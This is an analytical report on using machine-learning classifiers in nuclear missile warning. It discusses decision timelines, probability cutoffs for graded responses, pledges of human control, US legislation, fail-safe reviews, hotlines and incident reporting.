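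One study can test all five rows of the experiment. The rows have 32 possible combinations, so six teams in each makes 192 teams, with 96 on either side of every comparison. That is about 960 people, compared with the 580 Schneider and colleagues recruited. If none of the rows had any effect, five comparisons at the 5 percent level would still have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false finding. A 1 percent level removes most of this risk but requires 139 teams a side, or 278 in all. Testing whether one row changes the effect of another, such as whether a second sensor helps less when time is short, would require roughly four times as many teams to detect a difference of the same size.

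Giving each team several alarms would reduce the number of teams needed. If half the variation in choices comes from lasting differences between teams, ten alarms for one team provide about as much information as 1.8 independent results, and the requirement falls from 93 teams a side to about 52. The players would also experience the false alarms instead of reading about them. But a team's first false alarm will affect how it treats later alarms, so the organizers should randomize the order and analyze the first alarm separately.

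Panda and Reddie suggest using language models during preparation to check a scenario for inconsistencies and draft replies to players' likely questions, which would ease the problem of scripted intelligence. A few hundred trial runs with the models might also expose a badly worded option before 960 people see it. The organizers should not add those runs to the human results to reach 93.

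## Deciding what a machine warning may trigger

Before an American president can decide how to answer a missile attack, other people have to detect the missiles, check the warning and get the president on the line. According to Falcone and colleagues, plans for launch on warning allow about 30 minutes in all. Launching takes at least 5, which leaves at most about 25 for everything else. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, estimates that less than 20 minutes may remain for the decision itself.

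The next table shows one way the time might pass. The total and the last 5 minutes follow Falcone and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Minutes | Step | Time machine learning could save |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the missiles' heat | A few seconds, by recognizing fainter plumes |
| 1–3 | Operators check the warning | Up to 2 minutes |
| 3–9 | Commanders confer and wait for radar | Almost none, because the missiles must first rise above the radar's horizon |
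| 9–13 | Aides reach the president and explain the warning | Perhaps 1 minute, by preparing the briefing |
| 13–25 | The president decides | None |
| 25–30 | Crews launch | None |

If the president got all three saved minutes, the time to decide would grow from 12 minutes to 15. But the operators' two minutes would probably be lost, because commanders would still be waiting for radar until minute 9.

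Aides could call the president earlier, on satellite data alone. With the hypothetical system's 10 false alarms a year, that would mean about 10 mistaken calls a year. If aides waited for confirmation from a second sensor that repeats 1 percent of those false alarms, there would be one mistaken call every 10 years. So whether a faster classifier gives the president more time depends mostly on the rule for when aides call.

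A faster classifier helps least when a missile's flight time is shortest. If a submarine's missile would land in 12 minutes, crews would have to start launching at minute 7, but on the schedule above, the briefing ends at minute 13. Even if coastal radars cut the wait by four minutes and software saved three more, the briefing would end at minute 6, leaving the president one minute to decide.

Changing the deadline could give a president far more time than any classifier could. Falcone and colleagues favor "decide under attack," an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could order some forces to carry out a delayed strike, then cancel the order if the warning proved false. Because the strike would go ahead even if the president died or lost contact in the meantime, the president would not need to rush.

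That last feature is also the plan's main danger, because a failed cancellation would turn a false alarm into a nuclear strike. Suppose the president gives a delayed order on the hypothetical crisis-week alarm, which has a 95 percent chance of being false, and cancellations fail once in 1,000 times. The chance of a mistaken strike is then about 0.1 percent, compared with 95 percent for an immediate launch. However, an enemy who could fake an attack and then jam communications would make cancellations fail much more often.

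### Does better warning make crises safer?

Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI could give leaders more time to think and to calm a crisis, because a model can find patterns in sensor data faster than a person. Fewer false alarms would also mean fewer chances for a mistake. In 1979 and 1980, officers ended false alerts by comparing their screens with direct sensor readings, and software could make that comparison within seconds. But Messmer says governments must first understand the risks, including how a model trained mostly on peacetime data will behave in a crisis.

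Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, list scholars who disagree about how autonomous systems and AI affect stability. Horowitz, with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, has argued that these technologies can be stabilizing. Christopher Chyba, James Johnson and Andrew Futter fear that machines will escalate a crisis before people can step in.

Pessimists argue that AI can contribute to escalation even if machines never fire weapons themselves. SIPRI warns that a recommendation nobody can explain may bias a leader toward acting, and that this can happen even in conventional systems unconnected to nuclear weapons. For example, one state might use AI in a cyberattack on a satellite that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Falcone and colleagues add that a classifier trained too heavily on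 Russian and Chinese missiles could misread a new North Korean one. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that faster processing may also weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision.

A more accurate warning system can make a mistaken response more likely. Suppose officials act on any warning with more than a 10 percent chance of being true. In the invented crisis week, an alarm from the system with 10 false alarms a year has a 5 percent chance of being true, so they do nothing. Engineers then cut false alarms to one a year without losing any detections. The next alarm has a 34 percent chance of being true, so the officials act on it. The chance that they will act on a false alarm that week has risen from zero to about 2 percent.

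They may be right to accept that risk, since they would now also respond to a real attack. Still, a government that used to wait has adopted launch on warning because its sensors improved. In an ordinary year, the same improvement only helps. An alarm would have only a 0.1 percent chance of being true, so nobody would act on it, and officers would have nine fewer alarms to check. The pessimists therefore have a stronger case in a crisis, though the optimists seem right about peacetime.

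A third group thinks both sides pay too much attention to the sensors. Its best-known member is Richard Betts, who blamed leaders more than intelligence collectors for the worst surprises. The historical cases give this view good support. Faulty data started the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and people who doubted the data stopped them. In 1973 Israel had accurate photographs of the Egyptian buildup but misjudged what they meant.

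Politics can also lead a government to give machines more control than their accuracy justifies. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. They found some evidence, though inconsistent, that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective when an automated system would carry it out. A leader might therefore automate a launch so that rivals believe nobody could stop it, and better sensors would not remove that motive. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and survey answers about an imaginary invasion are only a rough guide to what a government would do.

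The three views predict different results, so evidence could separate them.

| What to measure | If better warning helps | If it adds danger | If politics matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' time to decide in exercises, before and after a new classifier enters service | Rises | Stays the same or falls | Depends on procedures and on who is in charge |
| Reliance on launch on warning afterward | Falls | Rises | Follows relations with rivals |
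| Mistaken strikes in crisis games when teams get a better sensor | Fewer | More | About the same |

Only governments can collect the first kind of evidence. Outsiders can sometimes observe the second, but a country that buys new sensors is often worried about a rival, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The third would be the cheapest, and researchers could get it from the 192-team experiment.

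### Matching the response to the warning

The rule for acting sets a separate cutoff for each response by comparing the loss from responding needlessly with the loss from failing to respond to a real attack. The ratios below are invented, and a government would have to choose its own before a crisis.

| Response | Can the government undo it? | Needless response : failure to respond | Respond if the chance of attack exceeds |
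|---|---|---|---|
| Point another sensor at the launch site | Yes | 1 : 99,999 | 0.001% |
| Quietly call in staff and crews | Yes, unless the other side notices | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| Call the other side | Mostly | The rule does not fit | No minimum |
| Send bombers up | Yes, but the other side will probably notice | 1 : 49 | 2% |
| Fire interceptors at incoming missiles | No | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Launch a nuclear strike | No | 99 : 1 | 99% |

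In an ordinary year, an alarm from the invented system has a 0.01 percent chance of being true, which is enough to justify checking with another sensor. In the crisis week, the chance is 5 percent, which also justifies calling in crews and perhaps sending up bombers. If a good second sensor confirms the alarm that week, the chance rises to 83 percent, enough to justify firing interceptors but not launching a strike. An official who thinks a needless strike is no worse than a failure to retaliate would launch at 83 percent. How to weigh those two errors is a question of values, which governments should debate in peacetime.

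The rule is meant for responses that are useful when the warning is true. The phone call is an exception because it is most useful when the warning is false, since the other side may be able to explain what the sensors detected. A low chance of attack is therefore no reason to skip the call.

The interception row assumes that the target is a missile. If it might be an airliner, the loss from a mistake includes everyone on board, and the required probability could easily exceed 50 percent. The crew that shot down Flight PS752 needed much better evidence before firing than a crew intercepting an incoming warhead would need.

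Testers cannot show that any warning system meets the standard in the last row. For a single alarm in the crisis week to have a 99 percent chance of being true, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 190 years. Proving that at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take nearly 580 years of testing without a false alarm. In an ordinary year, the limit would be one false alarm in 100,000 years. A classifier's warning should therefore never be enough to trigger a strike, however high its score.

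### Precautions that the other side can see

Sending up bombers appears to do little harm in the table because commanders can recall them, but the other side has classifiers too. Suppose the other side estimates a 1 in 100 chance of an attack this week, and expects bombers to take off in 90 percent of weeks with an attack and 5 percent of weeks without one. When its sensors correctly detect the bombers, its estimate of the chance of an attack rises to about 15 percent. If it uses the same cutoffs, it will send up its own bombers.

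A government that takes a precaution after a missile alarm may prompt its rival to send up bombers. If it detects those bombers taking off a few minutes after the alarm, it may treat them as confirmation, although its own precaution caused the takeoff. This circular reporting between rivals can happen even if every sensor is working perfectly.

The loss from a needless alert has to include the other side's reaction to it, which pushes the probability required to justify an alert above 2 percent. Secrecy helps only partly, because hidden preparations, if discovered, will look more like a surprise attack than open ones would. A visible precaution is safer if a phone call explains it, and safer still if it stops short of what an attacker would do. For example, crews can wait in their aircraft with the engines off.

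Only the first response in the table, pointing a second satellite at a hot spot, is a good candidate for full automation. A program that does this can waste fuel or leave another area uncovered, but both mistakes are small. The other responses need a person, and it is harder to decide what that person must be able to do.

### Promises of human control

On November 16, 2024, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes this statement and a broader one by France and Britain that covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions."

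If a classifier mistakes a space launch for an attack and a president believes the warning and fires, nobody has broken the US-China promise, because a human still made the decision. The French and British wording also covers the warning, because it includes the word "informing". General Cotton used similar wording when addressing the Senate in 2025, so the United States has described its own policy more broadly than it did with China.

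Even an almost fully automatic system can satisfy a narrow promise that a human will make the launch decision. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. It used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure, with no machine learning. If someone switched it on and it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found none, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. The officer would have had little to base the decision on except the system's indication that the leaders were dead.

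Foreign governments cannot check these promises, because a satellite image cannot show whether a person or a machine is evaluating a warning. The promises still have some value because they give each government's officials something to cite when a colleague proposes more automation, and give diplomats a place to start.

In a resolution, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole command system and urged nuclear states to publish how they put this into practice. The vote on December 1, 2025 was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

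These votes show little support among nuclear states for a rule that covers warning as well as launch. They do not show that the opponents want machines to launch weapons, since several had already promised not to allow that. The resolution also calls for the total elimination of nuclear weapons and for more openness about command systems, either of which a nuclear state might dislike. General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding.

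Diplomacy in 2026 did little to change this. November talks on autonomous weapons, a separate subject, ended with an agreement to keep talking and did not settle whether any rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On December 4 the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

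### Time, data and authority to disagree

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that human control means little if leaders depend on a machine's assessment or have no time to do anything else. Falcone and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional sergeant in 2028. He has less than two minutes to evaluate an alarm, and a recent upgrade has cut off his access to the raw sensor data, so he has no basis for choosing which of two buttons to press.

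A person in that position needs three things. One is enough time to check an alarm against the raw data, which an office can measure in exercises. If the check takes officers four minutes and the procedure allows two, they cannot complete it.

The person also needs evidence that did not come from the classifier. Higgins recommends that leaders always have independent sources, that officials use several algorithms trained on different data, and that warning systems keep working if the AI fails. A commander can test whether the system works without the AI by switching the classifier off during an exercise. If the staff then cannot tell whether an attack is under way, they had no independent basis for disagreeing with the classifier while it was on.

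Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook. Strategic Air Command's duty officer lacked it until June 1980, because the rules required an alert at any sign of attack. Petrov rejected a false warning in 1983, and Messmer writes that his superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol. Any officer who heard about the reprimand would have learned to pass on the next warning. A useful question for a warning center is when someone there last rejected a machine's warning and what happened to that person.

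Trainers can test all three together by planting false warnings that an officer could recognize as false from the available evidence. If 19 out of 20 officers pass them on, the center does not have human control in any useful sense, even if its manual requires it.

### American law and Pentagon policy

American law protects the launch decision better than the warning. A defense act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that the use of AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* quotes this text and points out that keeping a person in the final decision does not solve AI's other problems. The policy applies only after the president has decided, so it does not address a false alarm that led to the decision.

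Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive covers weapons, so a classifier that only issues warnings probably falls outside it.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." People would have to be able to supervise other systems, stop them and take manual control. Those systems would also have to record how they selected targets and give their controllers enough data to monitor them. These requirements nearly guarantee that operators will have the data they need to disagree with a system, but not that they will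 have time to do so. The draft also leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The draft was not law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check these systems against adaptive adversaries. That work needs more staff because red teams try again after every fix, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

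The Pentagon's AI acceleration strategy of January 2026 emphasizes speed, calling for an "AI-first" force and for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. A month may be enough to test a program that drafts memos, but it takes about three years to show that a warning system raises fewer than one false alarm a year. The 30-day goal applies to commercial models, mostly language models, so it matters most where such a model summarizes a warning.

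Two months later, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to Kimball's speech. In the statement, the commander mentioned analyzing large data streams but did not specify whether these include attack warnings. The language is stronger than in 2024, when officials mostly described what AI might offer.

### Reviews and risk assessments

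A nuclear fail-safe review is a periodic, independent check of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct one that covers AI. It argues that older reviews assumed systems mostly behave as designed and engineers can test them adequately, and that both assumptions may be false for AI.

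These reviews are best at finding faults in how a system is put together. A good review before November 1979 would probably have flagged that NORAD ran simulated attacks on equipment connected to live displays, since NORAD itself had already asked for a separate test computer. But a review could not have ensured that anyone would fund the computer.

A review held every few years also goes out of date as soon as engineers retrain the classifier. The government should repeat the relevant part after each retraining, each new data feed and each change to who receives the output. Reviewers should also examine systems that aren't labeled nuclear, because AI can influence a nuclear decision through ordinary intelligence analysis. A national review covers only one side, and two countries that each have a safe system could still alarm each other, as in the bomber example above.

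Risk assessment happens before a system enters service. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard procedure for American nuclear systems. Testers would measure errors under realistic conditions, attack the system as an enemy might, and try it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The last test is particularly valuable because an officer who catches planted errors when rested may approve everything when tired. The memo also recommends adding two Pentagon technology offices to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for nuclear forces.

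The memo does not set an error rate that would keep a system out of service. Without a limit chosen in advance, officials can find a serious risk, write it down and deploy the system anyway. They can use the table of responses to set that limit. For an alarm in a crisis week to justify sending up bombers at a cutoff of 2 percent, the invented system can have at most about 25 false alarms a year. At a cutoff of 10 percent, it can have fewer than 5. The assessment should state which responses the system is good enough to support, and the display should show them to the officer on duty.

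### Hotlines, launch notices and incident reports

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1988 agreement, they promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile tests. Both arrangements work without machine learning, and both let one country explain to the other why a missile is in the air, which a classifier cannot do.

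A simple denial is weak evidence. Suppose an innocent government always denies that it is attacking, and an attacker denies it 90 percent of the time. A denial then lowers the chance of attack in the crisis week from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. An explanation that can be checked is much more useful. If the government says that its rocket is carrying a satellite and will turn east in two minutes, radar can soon show whether it turns.

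A call also has to fit into the 25 minutes. If the two governments take 15 minutes to connect the right people and a translator, the call is useless for missile warning, though it could still prevent a clash between ships. They can measure the connection time in unannounced drills. Higgins suggests strengthening crisis channels with AI in mind, and one step would be to agree in advance on a short message meaning that a system has malfunctioned and its owner did not order what it did.

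Launch notices fail when they get no further than a foreign ministry, as happened with Norway's in 1995. Officials can test the route by sending a harmless notice and timing how long it takes to appear on a radar operator's screen. Notices cover only planned launches, so they don't help with an accident, a sunlit cloud or a failed chip. Political conditions for such arrangements have also worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026.

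Incident reports help only in later crises. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses in military AI. NORAD lacked such a record, so it could not spot a pattern in its own false messages before June 1980. If the repository had existed in the spring of 2026, the false report about the Chinese ship would have belonged in it, and other commands might have learned of the error months before CNN's story.

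The repository depends on people being willing to report their mistakes. In civil aviation, the United States has run a confidential reporting system since the 1970s that gives pilots some protection from penalties if they report an unintentional error. Military analysts would need similar protection. The repository should also count how many readings each system processed, because 10 reported failures could come from an unreliable system that is rarely used or a reliable one that is used heavily. It should also record rejected warnings, with the reason the officer gave and what the object turned out to be.
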